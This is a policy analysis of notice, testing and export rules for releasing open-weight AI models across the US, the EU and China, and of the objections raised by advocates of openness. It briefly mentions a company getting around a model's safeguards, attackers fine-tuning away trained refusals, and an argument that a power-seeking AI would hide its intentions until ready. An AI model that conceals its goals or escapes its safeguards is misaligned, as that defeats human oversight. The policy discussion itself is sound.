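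### Why export rules stop at publication

American export controls, the most obvious way to stop a file from leaving the country, mostly don't apply to published weights. The Export Administration Regulations exclude software and technology that have been "published". An owner publishes unclassified software by making it available to the public without restricting its further distribution, and posting it on an open website is enough. Uploading weights under the MIT licence therefore takes them outside the rules.

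The exclusion protects scientific exchange and avoids constitutional disputes about controlling speech. It also spares officials from issuing licences that would achieve nothing, such as one for sending a file to someone in Brazil who could already download it.

The Biden administration kept the exclusion for published weights when it wrote an export rule specifically for model weights in January 2025. The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

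On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export powers to require a licence before any foreign person, even someone in the United States, could have access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). An article in Lawfare calls the order the first American export control on an AI model, as opposed to the chips that train one. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised it as a model without borders.

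Officials could send a similar letter to an American lab that had announced an open release, provided it arrived before the upload, because unpublished weights are still subject to the regulations. The lab could reply that the regulations let it publish, and that publication ends the government's control. It is unclear how a court would rule. But if labs had to file notice thirty days before release, officials would at least know when to send the letter. A lab might therefore fear that a notice rule would in practice let officials block a release, even if the rule itself gave them no such power.

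Commerce could also narrow the exclusion, as it has done for guns. Files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm remain subject to export controls even when someone posts them online. A similar exception for the weights of the most dangerous models would bind American developers and hosts. It would also invite a free-speech lawsuit, and it would not stop people abroad from passing on copies they already had. Khawam concludes that export controls can still help after a release, but only at the right "chokepoints".

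A model's answers may also contain technical information that is itself under export control, and Just Security points out that this problem remains whatever the government decides about weights. Export control rules were written for a known sender who passes fixed information to a known recipient, but an open-weight model produces new text for anyone who runs it, and its developer doesn't see that text.

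The same rules could hinder a lab that wants to warn a foreign government. According to Lawfare, confidential test results generally don't count as published, and even an informal talk with foreign nationals about how a model could help turn anthrax into a weapon might need government authorisation. An American lab might therefore need a licence to send detailed biological test results to officials in London or Brasília before a release, even though it could post the weights without one. Any scheme of notice between countries would first have to resolve this problem.

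### European notice starts with training

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will.

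The Hangzhou model shows how early that can be. With 60 billion weights in use at a time, it would pass 10^25 operations after about 28 trillion of its 40 trillion training tokens, but its developer would know this in advance from the training plan. If the lab settled the plan in September, intended to offer the model in Europe, and released the weights on 1 March, the Commission should hear of the model more than five months before the release. No American or Chinese rule gives officials that much time.

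Such an early notice cannot contain much. The model doesn't exist yet, so there are no test results, and the Act requires only the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. The developer may not have decided whether to publish the weights. Still, the legislators explain in the Act's preamble that early notice is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, since it may be harder to make a developer comply after the release.

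The duty to notify the Commission depends on the computing used to train a model, not on its release, so the lab doesn't have to give a release date or send a second notice when it decides to publish the weights. If it sells the model as a hosted service for six months and then publishes the weights, it has to reassess the risks, but it doesn't have to notify the Commission of the change that matters most for misuse.

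The amount of computing used to train a model is also an imperfect guide to its danger. NTIA warned in 2024 that measures of model size go out of date, citing a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights that beat a Llama 2 model with 70 billion on several benchmarks. The Act partly allows for this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its test results and number of users, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such a model. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.

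### The open-source exemption

The EU AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt from both duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

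Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't count as "free and open-source" if it bans commercial use or requires some users to obtain a separate commercial licence. DeepSeek's MIT licence should qualify. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably doesn't, because it requires larger companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement.

The European exemption for open models doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Their developers must still evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. An open licence therefore reduces paperwork only for weaker models in Europe, while the American framework exempts American open models regardless of capability.

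The Act also applies to developers outside the Union if they place a model on the Union market, and its preamble lists direct download as one way to do so. A Chinese lab must appoint a representative in the Union before placing a model that carries systemic risk on that market.

### The report under the Code of Practice

The Act doesn't specify what counts as an adequate evaluation. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, gives more detail. Companies may sign it or show another way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025.

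A company that signed the safety chapter promises to write a Safety and Security Model Report for each model with systemic risk. The report describes the model, the risks the company examined, the tests and safeguards it used, and why the company believes the remaining risk is acceptable. The company also promises not to put the model on the market if it can't reach that conclusion.

The Code requires safeguards robust enough to withstand pressure such as hostile fine-tuning, taking into account how the company plans to release the model. For an open release, trained refusals alone are therefore unlikely to be enough. The Code's suggested measures include opening access in stages and not publishing the weights at first. The company's commitment to protect the weights from theft ends once it publishes them.

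The report has to reach the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full version up to 15 business days later if it submits an interim report on time. The company doesn't need the AI Office's approval or a reply before it releases the model. The AI Office may therefore know for half a year that a model is coming and still receive the evidence about its dangers on the day the weights are published.

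### What the Commission can enforce

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models that were on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher only for companies with turnover above €500 million, so the maximum fine for most start-ups that publish weights is €15 million.

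The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers are strong for a closed model, but for published weights they would mainly affect European hosts and businesses, since a recall can't reach private copies. The Commission's powers would be far more useful in the months between the first notification and the upload, when it could ask the developer what it plans to release and which tests it has run. The Act allows this, but sets no deadline for the developer to decide whether to publish the weights.

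| Rule | Who is told | When | Must the release wait? | Are open weights covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal framework, August 2026 | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | Only if the developer agrees to take part | No, as reported in August |
| California's SB 53 | The public | Before or at deployment | No | Yes, above 10^26 operations |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The public | Before or at deployment | No | Yes, above 10^26 operations |
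| US export controls | The Commerce Department, if a licence is required | Before the export | Yes, if a licence is required | Generally not once published |
| EU AI Act, notification | The European Commission | Within two weeks of meeting 10^25 operations, or of knowing that the model will | No | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice, model report | The Commission's AI Office | By the time the model goes on the market | Not for approval, but the company must first find the risk acceptable | Yes, for models with systemic risk whose developers signed the safety chapter |

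## What forms of notice and assessment have been proposed?

Under California's law and the European Code of Practice, officials might not see a model's test results until the day its weights go public. Most proposals since 2024 would give someone those results earlier. They differ mainly on who should do the testing and what should happen when the results are bad.

### A register of models

The least demanding proposal, and one of the oldest, is a registry. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed that each government keep a database of frontier models and require developers to enter a model before they deploy it to the public. The threshold for registration would be just above the models of 2024, so that it would cover the next generation. An entry would include the model's size, architecture, training data and computing, whether it is open source, and the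 results of any tests the developer had run. Developers would mostly report what they already knew, so a lab that had never tested its model for hacking would have little to report about that risk.

The proposed register would not require a waiting period or a licence. A lab could file its entry the evening before releasing a model, and officials could not refuse the entry even if the test results were alarming. McKernon and colleagues chose this design to keep the burden on developers small, and they see the register as a foundation for later rules, like the registers in other industries. European chemical suppliers, for example, must register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year.

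McKernon and colleagues propose a more original way to enforce registration. Companies that use a frontier model would have to check that it is on the register. A developer that failed to register would also pay a fine set as a share of its annual turnover, but the proposal relies mainly on the check. This suits open-weight models because a Chinese lab can ignore an American fine but may not want to lose the American banks and cloud companies that would otherwise run its model. The check would not stop attackers, because they would use a model without consulting the register.

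McKernon and colleagues propose a registry in which developers would review their entries twice a year. A government that adopted this design would have to count publishing a model's weights as a separate deployment. Otherwise, a lab could register a hosted model in January, publish its weights in March and not correct the entry until July.

### Evidence of safety first

*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a tiered approach in which a lab would publish an advanced model's weights only with credible evidence that the risks could be mitigated. Otherwise, the lab would withhold the weights or restrict access. The approach applies only to advanced general-purpose models. The ten most downloaded open text models in July 2025 included five advanced ones released within the previous year, and some of the ten were about 400 times as large as others.

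In 2024, NTIA recommended that the government restrict weights only if there was significant evidence of risk. The tiered approach reverses that default. If careful tests of a new model were inconclusive, the lab would publish the weights under NTIA's approach but withhold them under the tiered approach until there was better evidence, which could take a month or several years.

The argument for the stricter default is that releasing weights is irreversible, while a lab that waits can still release them later. In its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from AI, also asked for robust evaluations of whether releasing weights is safe. But it warned that no reliable method exists for ruling out unexpected capabilities after training. Because nobody can prove a model safe, "credible evidence" has to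 mean something less than proof, and whoever defines it will decide which models are released. *Beyond the Binary* gives that job to AI safety institutes, outside experts and international oversight bodies, and leaves enforcement to governments.

A lab can gather such evidence through a staged release. In Thinking Machines' version, defenders first use the model through a monitored service to find and patch weaknesses. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune it on the company's servers to build protective tools, much as the winning team in an American defence agency's contest fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Vetted safety researchers get "white-box" access, which lets them examine and alter the model's internal workings. The public gets the monitored service before any full open release.

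The public stage can produce evidence that a laboratory test can't, because the company sees how large numbers of people try to misuse the model while it can still close their accounts. If the model looks too risky, the company can keep it at that stage and release the weights later, once defences have improved.

Thinking Machines has not yet set dates, pass marks or stopping conditions for its plan, though it intends to publish more detail. The plan binds only the company, which can change it. The company wants the stages to move quickly because lessons from an old model soon stop being useful to defenders. A rival's release would increase the pressure to move quickly.

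### Compulsory tests

In Anthropic's July statement, Dario Amodei called for governments to require testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). He welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He thinks tests should determine whether open weights add risk and whether developers can reduce it.

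The statement doesn't specify who would run the tests, how long they would take or what result would stop a release. Some people had accused Anthropic of trying to protect its business, and a compulsory test could have that effect, because a closed model's filters and monitoring would count in its favour while an open model would have to pass without them. This handicap reflects a real difference between the two, so it doesn't justify dropping the test, but it is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write it.

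*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes requiring labs to submit frontier models for independent evaluation before releasing them in the United States. A lab could not release a model that failed. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access before the public. Any decision to block a model would have a time limit, and officials could reverse it.

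Sexton considers two possible examiners. The obvious one is CAISI, the government's testing centre, which could easily draw on classified intelligence. But its budget is $15 million, which Sexton would raise to at least $100 million, and the White House could influence a government examiner's decision. He cites the June order against Fable 5, which officials issued after another company told them it had found a way around the model's safeguards. They had no systematic finding that Fable was riskier than its rivals. The alternative is a private auditor licensed by the government and paid by the lab. It would be further from politics but might approve whatever its clients submit.

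The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would give private auditors 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce if they found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide before launch whether to block a model. That may be tolerable for a closed model, because an order can still take effect after launch. But if a lab releases a model's weights, other people can copy them well within 72 hours.

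Sexton's scheme has no separate rules for weights. It needs a stricter test for releasing them than for offering a hosted service, as in DeepSeek's policy, because officials could reverse a mistaken block but not a mistaken approval. Requiring a licence to publish would also face free-speech objections in the United States.

### A trade for more releases

These designs would slow some releases, but Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer want to encourage more of them. The leading American labs have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let competitors work together against security threats such as theft and distillation. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), Gupta and colleagues propose giving this protection to labs that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule,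 each after an independent risk evaluation.

A published release schedule gives unusually long notice. If a lab promises new weights every April, software makers and hospitals can plan for April, although they won't know what the model can do until the evaluators have finished. The schedule also puts pressure on the evaluators, because if a model failed evaluation, customers would face a gap they had not planned for.

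The conditions apply only to labs that want the protection. A lab that already publishes its models freely may have little use for it, and a lab in Hangzhou probably has none. Offering protection on these conditions would therefore add evaluations mainly to releases that would not otherwise have happened, and would not affect the strongest open-weight models of 2026.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

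Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to be effective, so China has to take part. He thinks this may be possible because preventing biological weapons is in China's interest too. The US and Chinese governments have since held talks on AI, but not about model releases.

On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The results listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) include a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. As the summit began, Hedlin remarked that open-weight models were getting surprisingly little attention.

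The closest thing to prior assessment came in a speech on 10 November. Bessent expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods is much less than exchanging results, but could still be useful. If testers in both countries used the same hacking test, Chinese officials would find it harder to dismiss an American warning about a Chinese model and could repeat the test themselves before the weights were released.

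There is little sign yet of anything firmer. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Donald Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the AI agreement Bessent announced afterwards was for humans always to take part in military decisions that use AI. He did not mention notice of releases. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

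### Treaties that begin before training

Draft treaties go much further, and they would mostly apply before a model exists. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed plan, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

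These limits are so low that a lab could not train another model on the scale of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, let alone publish one. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that training gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 operations. They choose low limits because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because better methods get more out of the same amount of computing each year.

The agreement would also forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An H100 is an Nvidia AI processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them hold 1.28 terabytes, less than the 1.56 terabytes that Kimi K3's weights take up. Someone with a private copy could not fit the whole model on the largest unmonitored cluster allowed, and would have to run it slowly or in a cut-down form. The chip limit would therefore affect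 copies that people had already downloaded, which no rule about releases can do. But governments would have to find and monitor most of the world's AI chips, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a milder plan in which the United States and its allies would jointly train a frontier model, without interfering with other countries' models. The project would either offer the model through a hosted service or transfer it to licensed organisations in the participating states, which would host it themselves. Neither option would give the public the weights.

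None of these designs has legal force. Congress could enact the FRONTIER Act or a version of Sexton's scheme, which would bind labs that release models in the United States. The Manhattan Institute's conditions would bind labs that accepted the protection, and a treaty would bind the states that joined it.

Very few of the designs provide for notifying other countries. Under Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement, foreign officials would learn of a mid-sized model before training began, because the coalition would have to approve it. McKernon and colleagues want national registers to follow common standards so that governments can share information quickly after an incident, but each government would decide what to share. Amodei wants China included in the testing system but does not specify whether Chinese officials would see American results. None of the other designs would guarantee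 advance warning to a government such as Brazil's.

### One release under each design

Suppose a lab in Denver with 120 employees finishes a model on 4 January 2027 and wants to publish the weights on 1 March. Training took 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the amount that triggers notice to the European Commission. The lab has no hosted service.

All the figures in this example, including the length of the tests and of each stage, are invented because the proposals do not specify them. Testers spend four weeks on the model. After they retrain it as an attacker would, it completes an attack on a simulated company network in three out of ten attempts. The best open-weight model already available succeeds in one out of ten, and the best closed models succeed in eight. The new model provides no additional capability in biology.

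| Design | 4 January | 1 February | 1 March | Weights public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Nothing due | Nothing due | Entry on file | 1 March |
| Tiered release | Assessment begins | Tests show added hacking risk | Restricted access only | When the lab can show that it has mitigated the risk |
| Staged release | Defenders get monitored access | Vetted users can fine-tune the model | The public gets monitored access | 12 April at the earliest |
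| Sexton's compulsory vetting | Examiner receives the model | Model probably passes; trusted defenders get access | Public release | 1 March |
| FRONTIER Act | Auditor examines the model | No finding of imminent catastrophe | Public release | 1 March |
| Safe harbour, if the lab joins | Independent evaluation begins | Model probably passes | Scheduled release | 1 March |
| Agreement of Scher and colleagues | Training was already illegal | – | – | Never |

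The tiered approach restricts this lab more than any other proposal except the treaty. The model is well behind the best closed models, but it is more capable than any model people can already download, and the lab can't rely on refusals that users will remove. Unless the lab can remove the model's hacking ability in the four weeks between the test results and 1 March, it has to wait until defences improve or offer only restricted access.

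Staged release delays the lab by six weeks and costs it a good deal of money, because it would have to rent enough computing power to serve defenders and then the public. A company that already sells hosted access would spend much less on the same stages. Making these stages compulsory would therefore favour large labs unless someone else paid for the hosting.

Under compulsory vetting, the outcome depends almost entirely on the pass mark. Sexton would block models capable of catastrophic harm, so the Denver lab's model, which succeeded in three out of ten attempts against a network with no defenders, would probably pass. It would fail if the examiner required it to be no better at hacking than existing open models. Amodei's proposal could lead to either result, or it could exempt the lab as a start-up. If CAISI lacked the staff to start before 1 March because it was busy with larger companies'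 models, the tests would end on 29 March even for a model that passed easily.

If the retrained model had succeeded in eight attempts out of ten, as often as the best closed models, the lab could still publish on 1 March under the register, and its entry would include the result if the lab had paid for the test. The tiered approach would keep the weights private, the staged approach would probably keep the model at monitored access, and Sexton's examiner could block its release for a fixed period.

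Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor who judged a risk imminent and catastrophic would have 72 hours to notify the Secretary of Commerce. If the auditor reached that judgment on 1 February and used all of that time, the notice would arrive on 4 February, leaving the Secretary 25 days to issue an order before the planned release. But a lab that expected the finding could upload the weights on 2 February. To prevent this, the bill would need to bar the release of weights while an auditor's report is pending.

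A block could also lose its purpose if a foreign lab published an equally capable model while the block was in force. Sexton's examiner could then lift the block early, but the tiered approach would need a rule for this.

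## What do advocates of openness object, and what are the replies?

Most published defences of open weights argue only against a ban, which would restrict a lab far more than having to file notice thirty days before a release. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and points to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Both could be right about bans, but that wouldn't settle whether developers should have to disclose a planned release. Some objections do apply to notice, and the fear that it will grow into a licensing requirement applies to it most of all.

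### The July letter

Nvidia and 24 other organisations published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on 24 July 2026, while officials in Washington were discussing restrictions on Chinese models. The first signatories included IBM and the security company CrowdStrike. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, among them Amazon, SpaceX and the non-profit research group EleutherAI. Many signatories sell chips, cloud computing or hosting, and would earn more if open models spread.

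The letter's case is partly economic. It says open weights let hospitals, universities and small firms build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They also create competition among clouds and applications as well as developers, and let customers keep control of their data. The signatories argue on safety grounds, too, that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure.

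Advocates of openness concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions" but do not mention prior notice, and they praise the evaluation and testing that open weights allow outsiders to do. A company could agree with nearly everything they say and still accept a duty to give notice. The exception is their call for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", since prior notice is meant to allow action before harm is demonstrated.

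### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

According to the letter, attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. Hugging Face's experience supports this. After the 2026 break-in, a closed model refused to help with the investigation, and an open one completed it.

In Anthropic's reply, Dario Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customer control. But he did not accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, with biology as his main example, and wanted tests before release to settle the question case by case.

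thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, adds a point about timing. If attackers and defenders receive the same model on the same day, attackers can start at once, while defenders still have to find the flaws, write the patches and persuade users to install them. Defenders therefore need the better model first. Project Glasswing suggests how long a head start they might need, because after seven months thousands of reported flaws were still open.

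The two sides are talking about different periods. Attackers probably have the advantage in the first weeks after a release. A year later, a hospital that can run a capable model on its own network, without asking a provider, may be safer than one that can't. Giving defenders early access and then publishing the weights would help in both periods, but nobody can arrange this without knowing that a release is coming. The defensive argument is therefore a good objection to a permanent refusal but has little force against a notice requirement. It is also a reason to avoid a long wait, during which an organisation in Hugging Face's position would have to manage without the new model.

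Researchers also worry about losing access to open models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can modify open models and study them more freely than closed ones (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*). Developers depend on open models too, and by August 2025 they had shared more than 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Unlike a ban, prior notification would not put later versions out of their reach.

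### Is the evidence too thin?

AI Frontiers also makes the fullest case that open models should not carry a special burden. Its commentary judges risk by how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and how confident anyone can be in those two estimates. For frontier AI, that confidence is low. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* found it unclear whether AI would favour attackers or defenders in hacking, and how much it would help anyone make or use a pathogen. The commentary argues that governments do not restrict electricity or the web on evidence like that, so they should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce.

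Restrictions also have a drawback, which the commentary calls "digital feudalism". If open models must stay behind the frontier, small businesses and public agencies will have to rent their most important tools from a few companies and will be unable to inspect or adapt them.

One part of this case, that the best models give bad actors only negligible advantages, was reasonable in August 2025 but is now out of date. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Claude Mythos 5 on the British institute's simulated networks, and models of that class find thousands of serious flaws. There is still much less evidence of actual damage than of ability. Attackers had exploited only two of the catalogued flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. Someone who wants proof of catastrophic harm from an open-weight model before restricting any release can still say that there is none.

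The same commentary, however, accepts almost everything a notification scheme would require. It says governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with the American or British testing institute, and document why they decided to publish. It finds few good public-interest objections to this and argues that an early "heads up" would make officials less likely to overreact. Thin evidence is a reason to gather more, which is easiest to do before a model is released.

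Dries Buytaert, who created the web publishing software Drupal, proposes a similar threshold. In *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, he sets two conditions for blocking a release and wants clear evidence of both. Releasing the model must make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other available tools. Blocking it must also meaningfully reduce that danger, which it would not do if people could get the model from another country. He defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparable, which excludes fraud and ordinary hacking. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected that one eventually would.

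Buytaert applies the test only to blocking. For lesser measures, he would place obligations on whoever controls the relevant decision. Developers would be responsible for testing and release, hosts for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. He once favoured something like the American drug regulator, which approves each drug for particular uses, but a general model has too many uses for that. He now prefers the approach used for cars, in which governments set safety standards and manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them.

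Buytaert's conditions are demanding, and the second may be too strict. Whether a block reduces the danger depends on what a rival abroad does next, which officials can rarely show with clear evidence. A government that took the wording literally might never block a model, even one that should be blocked. The first condition is more useful here because officials can't apply it without test results for the unreleased model. Anyone who adopts Buytaert's test therefore needs some form of prior assessment.

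### Should governments wait for the first disaster?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expects open weights to become unsustainable but would leave them unrestricted for now. He expects the first serious crime committed with an open-weight model to bring restrictions soon enough, so his reason for waiting is mostly political. He argues that campaigning for restrictions before then would fail against a strong coalition and use up all the influence that people worried about AI have. He thinks they should save that influence for dangers that give no early warning.

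An AI system that meant to seize power would be such a danger, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready. He also thinks the supporters of open weights have a point. If AI becomes essential to everything, people could need to own a model to remain free rather than dependent on a few companies. He therefore thinks these supporters deserve the chance to show that good uses can keep up with bad ones.

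One worry is that a large biological attack might come without a smaller one before it. He answers that attacks would probably become more frequent as they became deadlier, and that hacking alone would get people's attention. That is a guess about how criminals would behave, and the consequences of being wrong would be very serious.

Even if he is right, his argument concerns bans. Waiting for a warning only works if officials can respond quickly and sensibly when it comes. After an attack with an open-weight model, they would need to know which other models have the same ability, which developers are about to publish one, and whom to call. Without filings and test results, they would have to find this out during a panic and would probably restrict far too much. A light notification requirement now would also use some political influence, but much less than a ban.

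### Would review protect the largest labs?

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, calls scrutiny of open models a path to regulatory capture, in which companies turn regulation to their own advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly sell closed models, have both warned officials about powerful open-weight ones. Axios observes that closed labs stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of their open competitors. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses the company, in the rest of its headline, of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good.

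Anthropic and OpenAI do not always want the same rules. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a version of a safety bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, public reports on the results, and penalties that the state's attorney general could enforce. OpenAI endorsed a later version without those provisions. Anthropic therefore supported rules that would burden itself, but this does not refute Sacks, because a rule that costs every company the same amount is a smaller burden for a large one.

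When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it simulated an attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. If a rule required every open-weight developer to spend about that much on a similar test of each model, each test would cost about 0.01% of annual revenue for a lab with revenue of $10 billion, and about 5% for a start-up with revenue of $20 million. A notification form that takes a few hours to fill in would not be a significant burden for either company.

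The usual reply is that small developers can be exempt, and Amodei supports exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. AI Frontiers objects that an open lab would abruptly lose this exemption when its model got near the frontier, just as the lab was about to become a serious competitor. It would then face uncertain liability under standards that closed developers mostly shaped.

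That objection is sound, and exempting labs by size would also miss some dangerous models, since a small company can train one. An exemption should depend on what the model can do, which someone has to test. It would be better for a public institute to run the tests or pay for them, so that a start-up would lose time but not 5% of its revenue. That would require far more than the $15 million a year that America's testing centre has. Until a government provides the money, capture remains a serious objection to compulsory assessment, but a very weak one to a filing requirement.

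The interests on the other side, including Nvidia's, deserve the same suspicion. An argument can be correct even if it benefits the person making it, so it is more useful to ask who would write the test and who would pay for it.

### Will foreign developers publish anyway?

The strongest open-weight models come from China, so an American rule could leave them untouched. An article in Just Security argues that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed, because innovation is spread across open releases, fine-tuning communities and developers on every continent. It adds that simply shutting down American open-weight development risks being the opposite of the right response. Advocates of openness also object that a ban on a published model binds only law-abiding companies and researchers, since everyone else can download it abroad.

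MacCarthy compares this objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments have restricted guns anyway, with good results for public safety, and they prohibit copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material even though some people break those laws too. He relies on cooperation with China to deal with attackers whom American law can't reach through hosts and cloud companies, and notes that the two countries' police already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres.

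The comparison with guns holds for casual misuse but not for determined attackers. Each gun has to be made and smuggled separately, while a single copy of a model file can supply everyone. A ban that keeps a dangerous model out of American offices may therefore do little to stop determined attackers, whom MacCarthy most needs to stop.

How much a unilateral refusal achieves depends on the order of releases. Suppose an American lab has a model ready in March and a Chinese lab will publish an equally capable one in May. Stopping the American release keeps attackers from getting its capabilities for two months, but it also leaves the market to the Chinese lab. If the Chinese lab publishes first, the refusal achieves nothing. Two months might be enough to fix some flaws but would not be enough to prepare for a pathogen.

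Notice does not have this weakness to the same degree, because a filing doesn't hand customers to a competitor. A thirty-day wait might, if the lab doesn't offer the model as a hosted service in the meantime. The more serious limit is that officials would hear only from developers the rule covers. Under an American filing duty that covered only American labs, they would have learned about Amazon's Ergo but not Kimi K3.1 Pro. Extending the duty to any developer that wants to sell through American clouds would help, since large Chinese labs want those customers, and DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their own government's registration within days. Officials would still get no notice from a developer that didn't care about the American market.

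### What about countries without frontier labs?

Open weights may be the only way for a government without a lab near the frontier to get a capable model that nobody else can switch off. The American order of June 2026 demonstrated the risk of relying on closed models when it led Anthropic to suspend two of them for everyone. Three providers account for roughly 88% of the AI that American businesses use through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, which sells open-weight models, but governments' own choices also support the argument.

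An index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China lists 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, including 50 language models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, written by one of the index's compilers, reports that 40 of the 50 disclose how they were built. Seventeen started from scratch, 19 built on an existing open-weight model and four did both, so more than half of the 40 depend on weights that someone else chose to publish. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes African developers' choice of model as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency.

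China's proposed export controls have made this dependence more uncomfortable. In October, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* discussed the controls' consequences for AI sovereignty. CNAS described the draft controls as a sign of a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for openness.

One reply is that free weights bring less independence than they seem to. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares Chinese open models to Huawei's earlier expansion in telecoms, arguing that the supplier gives the weights away but sells the computing and services around them, so users come to depend on it. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* agrees that the leading providers' advantage increasingly comes from the infrastructure, safety tools and compliance work around a model. It argues that Europe will gain sovereignty from open models only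 if it also invests in making them safe.

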